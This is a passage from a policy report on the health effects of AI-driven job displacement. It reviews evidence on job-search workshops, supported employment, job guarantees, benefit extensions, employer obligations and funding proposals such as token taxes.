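The Michigan researchers expected the workshop to help some people more than others, because it had done so in an earlier trial. Before assigning people to groups, they used a questionnaire on depressive symptoms, money worries and assertiveness to identify those at higher risk of depression. Only this higher-risk group clearly gained. The table shows the share of people in work, along with the results of a later British trial.

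| Group | Time after the workshop | In work, workshop group | In work, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, higher risk of depression | 6 months | 56% | 46% |
| Michigan, lower risk | 6 months | 59% | 62% |
| Britain, everyone who attended | 6 months | 20% | 18% |
| Britain, everyone who attended | 12 months | 23% | 20% |

Among the higher-risk people in Michigan, those invited to the workshop also had 0.22 standard deviations fewer depressive symptoms after six months. Their partners or close friends noticed less distress too, so the improvement was probably not just people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

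The Michigan figures include everyone invited, including the 46% who never came. If the workshop had no effect on people who stayed away, and higher-risk people attended at the same rate as others, the ten-point gain in employment implies a gain of about 19 points for those who attended.

The benefits lasted at least two years. In *Two Years After a Job Loss*, Vinokur, Schul and colleagues (2000) found that people invited to the workshop worked more, earned more a month and had fewer depressive symptoms than people sent the booklet, though their hourly pay was no higher. Fewer of them had had a probable major depressive episode in the past year. People at higher risk of depression no longer benefited more than others, but those who had started with little sense of control over their lives still gained the most.

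New jobs can explain only a small part of the improvement in mood. Being unemployed worsens mental health by about 0.19 standard deviations on average, so putting ten more people in every hundred into work should improve the group's average by only about 0.02, but the workshop improved it by 0.22. Even if work does several times more good for vulnerable people, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as greater confidence or the company of others in the same position. The two-year results also suggest this, since accounting for who had found work weakened the effect on depression only slightly.

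### Repeating the workshop abroad

*The JOBS Program*, the Michigan institute's own summary, reports that the results have been repeated in several countries. Vuori, Silvonen and colleagues (2002) ran a randomised trial of more than 1,200 unemployed people in Finland and also found the largest benefits among those at risk of depression.

The British results were weaker. *Group Work/JOBS II* (Knight, Lloyd and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the workshop, which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran in five areas of England in 2017 and 2018. Jobcentre staff offered it to 11,900 benefit claimants who were struggling to look for work, but only 2,596 turned up on the first day. After six months, 49% of those who attended had likely depression or poor wellbeing, compared with 59% of similar people who had not been offered the workshop. By twelve months the figures were 50% and 55%, and the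 difference could have been due to chance. Separate questionnaires on anxiety and depression showed no clear difference at either point.

The British trial also provides weaker evidence of cause. Knight and colleagues compared people who chose to attend a week-long course with a matched group, but those who attended may have been more determined than others with the same age, benefits and health. The ten-point gap at six months applies to the 22% who attended, and averages about two points across everyone who received an offer.

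The participants also differed. Half of those who attended in Britain said they had never had a paid job, whereas the Michigan participants had just lost one. Displaced office workers would be much more like the Michigan group, which is a reason to expect better results than in Britain.

In both countries, the workshop helped vulnerable people most. British participants with high anxiety or little confidence in their own abilities were about twice as likely as their comparison groups to be in paid work after six months. The workshop cost an average of £886 for each person who finished. Knight and colleagues estimate that each £1 spent returned £1.76 for anxious participants and £1.39 for those with low confidence, but less than £1 across all participants. A short, inexpensive questionnaire when people first claim unemployment benefit could identify those most likely to gain.

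### Individual Placement and Support

People with a serious mental illness usually need more than a workshop. Older services trained them in sheltered workshops first and looked for an ordinary job later, if at all. Individual Placement and Support (IPS) reverses the order. An employment specialist joins the person's mental health team, accepts anyone who wants to work, and within weeks starts looking for an ordinary paid job that suits the person's preferences. The specialist also advises on how earnings will affect benefits, and keeps helping the worker and the employer after the job starts.

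In the largest European test of IPS, Burns, Catty and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 312 people with psychotic illnesses in six cities to IPS or to the usual train-first services. Over 18 months, 55% of the IPS group worked for at least a day, compared with 28% of the others. The IPS group was also less likely to return to hospital (20% compared with 31%). Working for a single day is a modest measure of success, but the hospital figures suggest that placing people quickly did not make them more ill, as some clinicians had feared it would.

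Displaced workers are much more likely to have depression or anxiety than a psychotic illness. DWP's *Health-led Trials* (2023) describes two randomised trials in England that extended IPS to people with mild or moderate mental or physical conditions. In the West Midlands, according to DWP's *Health-led Employment Trial Evaluation*, people offered IPS were four percentage points more likely to work for at least 13 weeks in the following year, but IPS had no significant effect on their earnings, health or wellbeing. Among people out of work in the Sheffield area, it had no significant effect on employment or earnings.

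A companion report, the Learning and Work Institute's *Health-led Employment Trial Evaluation* (2023), found that some participants faced obstacles that IPS could not remove, such as a lack of suitable jobs or difficult family circumstances. IPS may also have had less room to improve outcomes, since people with milder conditions more often find jobs without help. IPS therefore seems a good service for displaced workers who develop a severe illness, but a poor choice as a general response to layoffs.

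### The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. Her account of what work provides besides pay grew out of that research. Marienthal is now part of the town of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the town.

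Kasy and Lehner helped design the scheme so that they could evaluate it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). People who had been out of work for at least nine months received about eight weeks of training, then either a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or a job at a new social enterprise. The enterprise provided childcare, gardening, carpentry and renovation, and some participants proposed their own projects, such as refurbishing the local museum. Jobs paid at least the minimum agreed by unions and employers, around €1,500 a month in 2020. Participants could refuse a job without losing benefits, but nobody did.

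Kasy and Lehner made three comparisons:

- They sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people, and chose at random which of each pair would start four months earlier. A survey in February 2021 compared the early starters, whose jobs had begun, with the late starters, who were still waiting.
- They compared the town's unemployment with a weighted average of similar towns, chosen before the scheme began.
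- They compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three of those towns, who had no prospect of a guaranteed job.

In the randomised comparison, the early starters averaged €1,280 a month in income, compared with €888 for those still waiting. They also scored higher on an index of the latent benefits of work and financial strain. The improvement was clearest for financial strain and recognition. Time structure rose only from 0.67 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference could be due to chance.

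Wellbeing rose from 0.58 to 0.73. That would be a large gain, but only 42 people answered these questions, and the margin of error runs from roughly no change to twice that gain. Kasy and Lehner call the result significant because they tested only for an improvement; it would be borderline in a test for change in either direction. Anxiety and depression improved slightly, but by amounts that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a useful reduction in depression.

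A year later, participants still scored better on the index of work's benefits than similar people in the other towns. That comparison includes more people but is less reliable, because about three quarters of participants answered the survey, compared with only 30% of people in the other towns.

Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the scheme took jobs from other residents, or that people who had recently lost work searched less hard while waiting to qualify. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point, but this effect is less certain because the same method would have shown a fall at least as large in around 30% of the comparison towns.

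Over the three and a half years, the employment service spent €1,092 a month on each participant, compared with €850 on similar people elsewhere, who mostly received benefits. The extra €242 a month is a modest cost for a paid job. But participants had been unemployed for an average of about four and a half of the previous ten years. An insurance manager who had just lost a salary of €5,000 a month would gain much less from a minimum-wage gardening job.

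### The Civilian Conservation Corps

The best evidence that job programmes can lengthen lives comes from the Civilian Conservation Corps, which the US government set up in 1933 for young men from poor families. They lived in camps, did outdoor work such as planting trees, and received food, medical care and $30 a month, most of which went to their parents. Aizer, Early and colleagues (2024), in *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*, linked the records of more than 20,000 enrollees to census, pension and death records. About a year of service was associated with roughly one more year of life. The men also grew taller and earned more over their lifetimes, although they were no more likely to have a job soon after leaving.

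Length of service was not random. Men who left early may have been less healthy or gone home because their families were in trouble. The researchers adjusted for many characteristics of the men and the places they came from, but some selection bias may remain.

Even if the whole effect is real, regular meals and access to a doctor probably explain much of it, because many of these men arrived underfed. A similar programme would do less for a well-fed graduate in 2026. The study is still unusually relevant to the hiring shortfall because it is about young people who struggled to start a career, rather than older workers who lost one. It also suggests that an evaluation after a year or two could miss the main benefit.

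### Training, wage subsidies and wage insurance

Governments spend most of their job-programme budgets on job-search help, training and subsidies to employers. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 evaluations of such programmes. On average, the programmes raised the share of participants in work by about 2 percentage points in the first year, 5 in the second and 9 after that. Job-search help works quickly but its effect fades, while training takes longer to work. Temporary jobs in the public sector did little to improve participants' later chances of ordinary work.

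These evaluations measured jobs and pay, not health, but the programmes' effect on depression can be roughly estimated by assuming that finding work reduces it as much as unemployment seems to raise it. Unemployment adds about 3,200 cases of depression per 100,000 people, so a programme that put five more participants in every hundred into work would prevent about 160 cases per 100,000 participants. That is a small benefit if the aim is better mental health, though most programmes would justify their cost, if at all, through higher pay.

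The main American scheme for displaced workers was Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and longer benefits for people who had lost jobs to imports. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. The evidence on how it affected earnings conflicts. An evaluation for the US Department of Labor in 2012 found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years later. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used differences in how readily officials approved applications, which avoids comparing people who chose training with people who didn't. It found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had vanished by the end.

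Hyman's result is more convincing, because workers who sign up for retraining often have the worst prospects. If a worker's pay rose from $50,000 to $55,000 a year, and the link found in Pennsylvania between pay and death rates held, the death rate would be about 5% lower. Among 100,000 displaced workers, that would prevent about 200 of the 4,000 deaths expected over ten years. This is an upper limit, because poor health also lowers pay.

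Wage insurance instead pays people who accept a lower-paid job. Under the same American scheme, workers aged 50 or over could get half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 to $36,000 would receive $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified were more likely to be in work over the next two years and earned more in total. The researchers estimate that higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments covered the cost.

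In principle, wage insurance fits the evidence on health better than most programmes, because it replaces some of the lost income and gets people back to work sooner. Nobody has tested whether it prevents illness. It also excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so an accountant who went from $90,000 to $60,000 would have received nothing.

Only a few studies have looked at training for people whose occupations are exposed to AI. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) used 1.6 million records from American public training programmes between 2012 and 2023 to compare people who trained with similar people who received only job-search help. Workers from highly exposed occupations earned more after training, but gained about a quarter less than workers from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29% less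 than those who chose more general training.

The comparison could overstate the benefits of training, since people who enrol may be more motivated. The gains also came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff, and may shrink when hiring is weak. Most of the records date from before AI could do much office work. Still, the finding about general training is a reason to be cautious about rushing displaced workers into courses on AI tools, which may be out of date before the course ends.

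### If there are too few jobs

Job-search help cannot create vacancies. If 100 people are competing for 80 jobs, a workshop for half of them may change who gets hired, but 20 people will still be out of work. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested for this effect in France by varying the share of young jobseekers in each area who were offered intensive counselling. Jobseekers offered counselling found stable jobs faster, but partly at the expense of others nearby who were not, and their advantage disappeared within a year. IPS also depends on vacancies, and in the European trial it worked less well where local unemployment was high.

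Card and colleagues found that programmes have larger effects when unemployment is high. But most of the evaluations compare participants with other jobseekers, so they overstate a programme's benefit if participants take jobs that the others would have got. This is most likely when jobs are scarce. The workshop's effect on mood might last even then, since little of it depended on finding work, but repeated rejection could wear it away.

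Creating jobs deals with the shortage directly, and governments can do it on a large scale. At its peak, the New Deal's Conservation Corps alone had about half a million men enrolled. One million full-time jobs at $15 an hour would cost about $31 billion a year in wages, before adding supervision and materials and subtracting the benefits saved. The harder problem is finding useful work that suits former programmers and claims handlers. Chan and colleagues warn that people can become dependent on such jobs. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector. These jobs can keep wellbeing high, but they leave people unwilling to accept ordinary wages and vulnerable if the state can no longer pay.

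Shorter hours would spread the remaining work among more people. If a firm needs 10% less labour, it can dismiss 10 of its 100 staff or move everyone from 40 hours a week to 36. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a British study of about 70,000 people, found that eight hours of paid work a week was enough to bring most of the mental health benefit of a job. People who work one day a week may have chosen to, or may have a partner's income, so the same hours could affect someone forced to accept them very differently. Laws that shorten the working week have a poor record of creating jobs. If weekly pay stays the same, employers pay more for each hour, and if it falls, workers lose income. Shorter hours are therefore better suited to avoiding layoffs than to finding work for people already displaced.

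Unpaid civic roles, such as helping in schools or caring for neighbours, are the cheapest option and have the least evidence behind them. Chan and colleagues suggest that they could replace some of what a job provides, but evidence from retired volunteers is a poor guide to how displaced workers would respond. In Gramatneusiedl, the clearest gains included relief from money worries, which an unpaid role would not bring. In an American poll cited by Chan and colleagues, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs for purpose and dignity, so norms could also be an obstacle. A civic role with a proper income might overcome both problems, but it would then be hard to distinguish from a created job.

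## What could governments and employers do before the layoffs come?

Much of the danger after a layoff comes early. If 100,000 displaced workers fared like the men in Pennsylvania, there would be 1,400 excess deaths over ten years, about 440 of them in the first year. In American counties, suicides rose in the three months after a mass layoff and then returned to normal.

Laws take much longer than that. California's governor signed a law on AI layoffs in September 2026, but it takes effect only in July 2027. The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025) went to committee in July 2025 and has not become law. Even after a law passes, benefits can arrive late. In its June economic policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) notes that many American states took months to pay emergency benefits during the pandemic because their computer systems were old.

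Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the scale of AI layoffs does not justify delay. The argument is strongest for measures that cost little if the layoffs never happen, or that would also help people who lose their jobs for other reasons.

### Seeing layoffs coming

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted mass layoffs from 1995 to 2012, and Hill and colleagues used its records to study benefits and suicide. Because the series ended, nobody can repeat the study for AI layoffs with the same data. Reviving it should be fairly cheap, since states still process the benefit claims it relied on. But the series would count people only after they had lost their jobs, and would miss layoffs of fewer than 50 people.

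The federal WARN Act usually requires an employer with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice before it closes a site or carries out a mass layoff. A layoff at a site that stays open counts only if it affects at least 500 people, or at least 50 people who make up a third of the staff. An insurer could therefore dismiss 300 of the 1,000 people in an office without notice, provided it doesn't shut a whole unit. AI displacement that thins out many departments at once could often fall outside the notice requirement.

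In 2025 New York began requiring employers to disclose on their layoff notices whether AI was a reason. No employer named AI in the following year, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. American employers have publicly attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI this year, and it is hard to believe that none were in New York, so some employers probably left AI off their notices. Companies may be happy to tell investors that AI has reduced their need for staff but reluctant to report it to the government. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer Giella interviewed, also blames unclear guidance about which layoffs count as AI-related and whether employers must answer.

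Other states are trying the same approach. Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026. California's new law will also require the state to publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement. According to Giella, a bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make firms and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor when AI leads to layoffs, and the department would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026, but neither has become law.

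The New York result suggests that these laws will produce little useful information if they require employers to state their motives. Anthropic recommends measuring what outsiders can observe, such as how much a firm uses AI. A notice could require employers to state which tasks the dismissed workers did, who or what will do those tasks in six months, and which AI systems the employer has bought. Researchers could then compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, without relying on anyone's explanation of a layoff.

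Exposure scores could in principle give an even earlier warning, because they rate occupations before anybody loses a job. The most influential ones date from 2023, when a team led by OpenAI counted a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it took without lowering quality. Lund, Euyang and colleagues point out in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that policy research still relies on these scores, although the models have improved a great deal. They describe a study in which Yin and colleagues had three newer models rate tasks using the same instructions. The average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

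Scores also differ widely. Frank and colleagues found that one published score typically explained only about 11% of the variation in another. They tested the scores against the share of each occupation's workers who were drawing unemployment benefits. For example, if a state has 9,700 accountants in work and 300 on benefits, the share is 3%. Even Frank and colleagues' combined score explained only about 30% of the variation in this share on its own, according to Lund and colleagues. Education, skills, region and season explained nearly 58% without any score.

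A government could reasonably use a combined score to decide which occupations to watch, but not to decide who qualifies for help. The benefit records that Frank and colleagues used may be more useful than the scores. State offices already record each claimant's last occupation, so a monthly count could show a sudden rise in claims from an occupation such as paralegals within weeks, though it would leave out anyone who does not claim.

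### Benefits that lengthen automatically

A law can set a threshold in advance and extend unemployment benefits as soon as unemployment crosses it. The United States has had such a rule since 1970, but Anthropic notes that it can respond late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Congress did not pass one until seven months into the recession that began in December 2007.

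Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) sets out a clearer rule, which would use the three-month average unemployment rate in the state or the whole country. The table applies this rule to a worker who receives $400 a week and is entitled to 26 weeks of ordinary benefits.

| Average unemployment rate | Additional weeks | Total weeks | Most the worker could receive |
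|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.5% | 0 | 26 | $10,400 |
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 | $15,600 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 | $20,800 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 | $26,000 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 | $31,200 |

The first 13 weeks would also start if the national average rose half a point above its lowest level in the past year. From today's 4.0%, that would happen at 4.5% instead of 5.5%. The rule will sometimes produce false alarms. Unemployment rose by about that much in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed. But a false alarm costs little because most people find work before they need the additional weeks.

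Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats built on this plan in October 2026. Their *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and to replace 75% of earnings, with a cap no lower than two thirds of the state's average wage. States would have until 2028 to comply. Blake (2026) explains in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the bill is unlikely to pass because its sponsors lacked a Senate majority when they published it.

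Anthropic suggests matching support to unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks, and would expand unemployment insurance at the 10% level. Since the Second World War, American unemployment has reached 10% only in the early 1980s, in 2009 and in 2020, so if 10% were the actual trigger, most recessions would end without the expansion. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, labour force participation and underemployment, and to design the measures beforehand.

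AI displacement could fail to trigger even the Senate's lower thresholds. If the displacement that Goldman Sachs forecasts came evenly over ten years, it would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate, too little to extend anyone's benefits.

A threshold for each occupation would be more sensitive. Suppose 200,000 people either work as claims handlers or are on benefits after doing so, and 6,000 of them, or 3%, are usually on benefits. The rule could extend their benefits whenever that share reaches 4.5%, one and a half times its usual level. If AI displaced 5,000 claims handlers within a few months, the share would rise to 5.5% and the extension would start, while the national unemployment rate would rise by only 0.003 percentage points.

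If benefits depended on a threshold for each occupation, two people who lost their jobs at the same office on the same day could get different benefits because of their job titles. Small occupations would also cross the threshold by chance. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to limiting this kind of help to particular industries, because restrictive eligibility rules were a weakness of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the old scheme for workers who lost jobs to imports.

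Requiring proof that AI caused the layoff would be worse. The October bill would pay "transition wages" to people displaced by AI for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrain. If workers in New York had needed an employer's notice naming AI to qualify, nobody in the state would have received the money in the past year. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends higher and longer benefits for everyone who loses a job, and warns that a separate AI programme would face disputes over eligibility and depend on Congress to renew it. Its case is convincing, because the health evidence gives no reason to treat a person replaced by software differently from one whose factory closed. An occupation threshold could still help decide where to send advisers, because a mistake there would not take away anyone's income.

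None of these rules would detect a hiring shortfall. If employers usually hire 10,000 new graduates as junior programmers and this year hire only 6,000, the other 4,000 have no earlier job in that occupation and cannot claim benefits, so the number of programmers claiming benefits stays the same. The unemployment rate for new graduates would be a better signal. It was 1.6 percentage points higher in early 2026 than three years before, so a threshold of one point would already have been met.

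The 2025 bill would also help these graduates directly. Its jobseeker's allowance, $250 a week for up to 26 weeks, would cover people who have never worked. Supporting all 4,000 graduates for the full period would cost $26 million. Anthropic also proposes payments to people who cannot find a first job, but only once disruption reaches the level it associates with 10% unemployment.

Meanwhile, the government is planning stricter conditions for unemployment benefits. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in November, would require claimants in every state to complete five job-search activities a week. Regular searching may help some people return to work sooner. Where jobs are scarce, it could mostly lead to more rejections, and people who are too depressed to keep up could lose their benefits.

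### What employers owe the people they dismiss

The benefits system can help people only after they lose their jobs, but employers can start earlier. American law requires very little of employers. The table compares the legal minimum for a claims handler who has worked for an insurer for twelve years and is one of 100 people it dismisses from an office of 400.

| | United States, federal law | Germany | Sweden |
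|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Five months | Six months |
| Severance pay | None | Set by a deal with the works council, often about half a month's pay per year of service | None by law |
| Health cover | The worker can keep the employer's plan by paying the full premium | Continues, with the employment agency paying while the worker draws unemployment benefit | Public system, unaffected |
| Help finding work | Depends on the state and employer | Sometimes up to a year in a "transfer company" that pays and retrains staff | Coaching from a job security council that employers fund, in firms with a collective agreement |

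German employers must also show that they have no other suitable job for the worker, and must consider length of service, age, dependants and disability when choosing whom to dismiss. Some American states go further than federal law. New York requires 90 days' notice of covered layoffs, and New Jersey requires large employers carrying out a mass layoff to pay a week's severance for each year of service, which would be twelve weeks for this worker.

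These protections plausibly reduce harm, but no study has isolated their effect on health. Swedish men who lost their jobs in the late 1980s had a 44% higher risk of death over the next four years, even though Swedish law already required notice. By contrast, the closure of Australia's car plants, which came with long notice and generous support, brought no measurable rise in mental health treatment. But this is only one case, and we don't know which part of the package mattered.

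Longer notice also does harm, because people's mental health begins to decline once they expect to lose their jobs. It probably does more good than harm if they can use the time to look for work, since those who find a new job quickly also recover quickly. An employer could give them paid hours for the search and let them leave early without losing their severance pay, since without either, six months' notice would mostly prolong their worry.

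Strict dismissal rules may also shift the harm onto people looking for a first job. An employer that cannot easily dismiss staff can shrink by hiring fewer people, as German manufacturers did when they installed robots. German-style protection would therefore not help the young Americans whom firms are not hiring, and could make it harder for them to find work. Notice and severance rules are less likely to discourage hiring than rules that restrict dismissal itself, because employers can work out their cost in advance.

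Health coverage is probably the most useful thing an American employer could add. At average premiums, paying for six more months would cost about $4,700 for a single worker and $13,500 for a family. OpenAI's list includes the further step of separating health care from employers altogether, so that a layoff could not interrupt it.

Job and mental health support could begin at the workplace before workers' last day. When an American employer files a layoff notice, a state "rapid response" team can visit the site to explain benefits and job services. The team could also hand out a short questionnaire to find the anxious and unconfident workers whom job-search workshops help most. It could start those workshops during the notice period and give everyone a crisis line number. Since suicides rise within three months of a mass layoff, a phone call a few weeks after people leave would be better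 timed than a counselling session on the day of the announcement.

In *The overlooked global risk of the AI precariat*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, Aziz also calls for mental health care in every plan for workers displaced by AI. She proposes trial centres that combine this care with retraining and community activities, which is a sensible but untested idea.

Employers could also avoid some layoffs. Anthropic advises firms to decide in advance how they will use the time that AI frees, instead of cutting staff by default. Under a work-sharing scheme, which the 2025 bill would require in every state, a firm can cut hours and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Someone who earns $1,000 a week, has a full benefit of $400 and loses a fifth of their hours would get $800 in wages and $80 in benefits. This works well in a temporary slump. If AI has removed the work permanently,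 work-sharing only delays layoffs, though the delay may be enough to avoid them if colleagues are about to retire.

### Who pays

Payroll taxes on employers fund most unemployment benefits in the United States. Firms whose former staff claim more generally pay a higher rate, which acts as a weak tax on layoffs but also gives employers a reason to dispute claims. The tax is weak because states need to tax only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. At that minimum, a rate of 5.4% comes to $378 a year, whether the worker earns $20,000 or $200,000. Taxing a larger share of wages would raise money without anyone having to decide which layoffs AI caused, but firms that use no AI would also pay more.

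Most of the new proposals would charge the technology industry instead:

- Wyden's plan, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes, would tax companies that run data centres and end some of their tax breaks.
- Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announces a federal trust fund for workers, which the companies that gain most from AI would finance.
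- An essay in The American Prospect, which Representative Greg Casar has published on his website, calls for a tax on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge their customers. It would pay for a large public jobs programme.

Two large unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, support Senator Mark Kelly's bill in statements collected in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Erika McEntarfer, who co-wrote the Stanford brief that found little sign of AI displacement so far, also welcomes the bill. Seeing few layoffs today is consistent with wanting to prepare for more.

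AI companies have also offered to contribute. OpenAI proposes shifting taxes from wages towards capital and setting up a public wealth fund. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share. It lists levies on AI use among possible sources of revenue if unemployment passes its historical peaks, but does not yet advocate any of these sources. It also wants every American to have an investment account, partly funded with shares in AI companies, but concedes that this would not help people who lose their jobs soon.

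Both companies stand to gain from a generous safety net because it makes rapid automation easier for the public to accept, and taxpayers might pay for much of it. Fortune (2026) reported that readers of OpenAI's paper questioned how far to trust the company's motives, and Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged many of the ideas politically unrealistic unless the disruption becomes severe. A company can therefore support them at little immediate cost. That is a reason to judge the proposals on their evidence, and groups with no stake in AI sales have made some of the same ones.

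A token tax would probably not slow job losses much. Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer $80,000 a year and the AI that replaces her costs $5,000. A 10% tax adds $500, and the insurer still saves $74,500. Only a 1,500% tax would remove the saving, and it would also stop hospitals and schools from using AI in ways that displace nobody. A low tax could still raise money, but only from AI use in general. If AI had replaced all 142,393 workers in this year's announced cuts at $5,000 each, a 10% tax on their replacements would raise only about $71 million a year. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes charging the tax at the point of sale, which makes it harder to avoid by moving computers abroad. A firm that runs a free model on its own machines would still pay nothing.

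Slowing adoption directly could be very expensive. Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise productivity by 15%. If that gain came steadily over ten years, delaying it by one year would cost the United States about 15% of a year's output, or $4.7 trillion. The same forecast implies at most about 100,000 excess deaths among 15 million displaced workers, a loss of $1.3 trillion at the government's value of a statistical life. Lost pay of $90,000 per displaced worker would add about another $1.3 trillion. Even if a year's delay prevented all of this harm, which it would not, it would cost more than it saved.

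The result depends on how much AI adds to output for each worker it displaces. If the same 15 million people lost their jobs for only a 3% productivity gain, a year's delay would cost about $0.9 trillion, and a delay that halved the harm would be worth it. The calculation also values a dollar of profit the same as a dollar of a laid-off worker's wages, which few people would accept. Anthropic supports government rules on the pace of displacement, but only at around 10% unemployment and only if they bind every firm, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. At 4% unemployment, paying for better benefits is almost certainly cheaper than slowing the technology.

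### How strong is the evidence for each option?

The table ranks the options by how good the evidence is that they would protect the health of displaced workers, starting with the strongest.

| Option | Evidence on health | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Job-search workshops for vulnerable workers, from the notice period onwards | Randomised trials found less depression among people who had recently lost jobs | Weaker results in Britain, and no trial has started before the layoff |
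| Higher benefits for everyone who loses a job | Several comparisons of American states found fewer suicides | Effect on deaths from illness unknown |
| Continued health cover | Fewer deaths among poor adults, less depression in a randomised trial | Displaced workers die at higher rates even where cover is universal |
| Automatic extensions of benefits | Indirect, from studies of longer benefits and of when the risk is highest | A national threshold can miss AI displacement |
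| Notice, severance and on-site support | One favourable case in Australia | No study separates the parts |
| Wage insurance | None, though American workers returned to work sooner | Less encouraging job results in Canada and Germany |
| Layoff records and AI reporting | None, because they protect nobody by themselves | Employers may not report AI as a cause |
| Token taxes, or slowing adoption | None | Could cost far more than the harm prevented |

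Governments should consider cost and timing as well as rank when deciding which of these measures to start first. Layoff records rank near the bottom, but they are cheap, and a country that starts collecting them after the layoffs will have no earlier figures for comparison. Automatic extensions also deserve a higher priority than their rank suggests, because they cost almost nothing while unemployment stays low. Workshops need trained leaders, and the Michigan researchers spent 240 hours preparing each leader, so a state that wants to offer workshops during a wave of layoffs has to begin training well before it.
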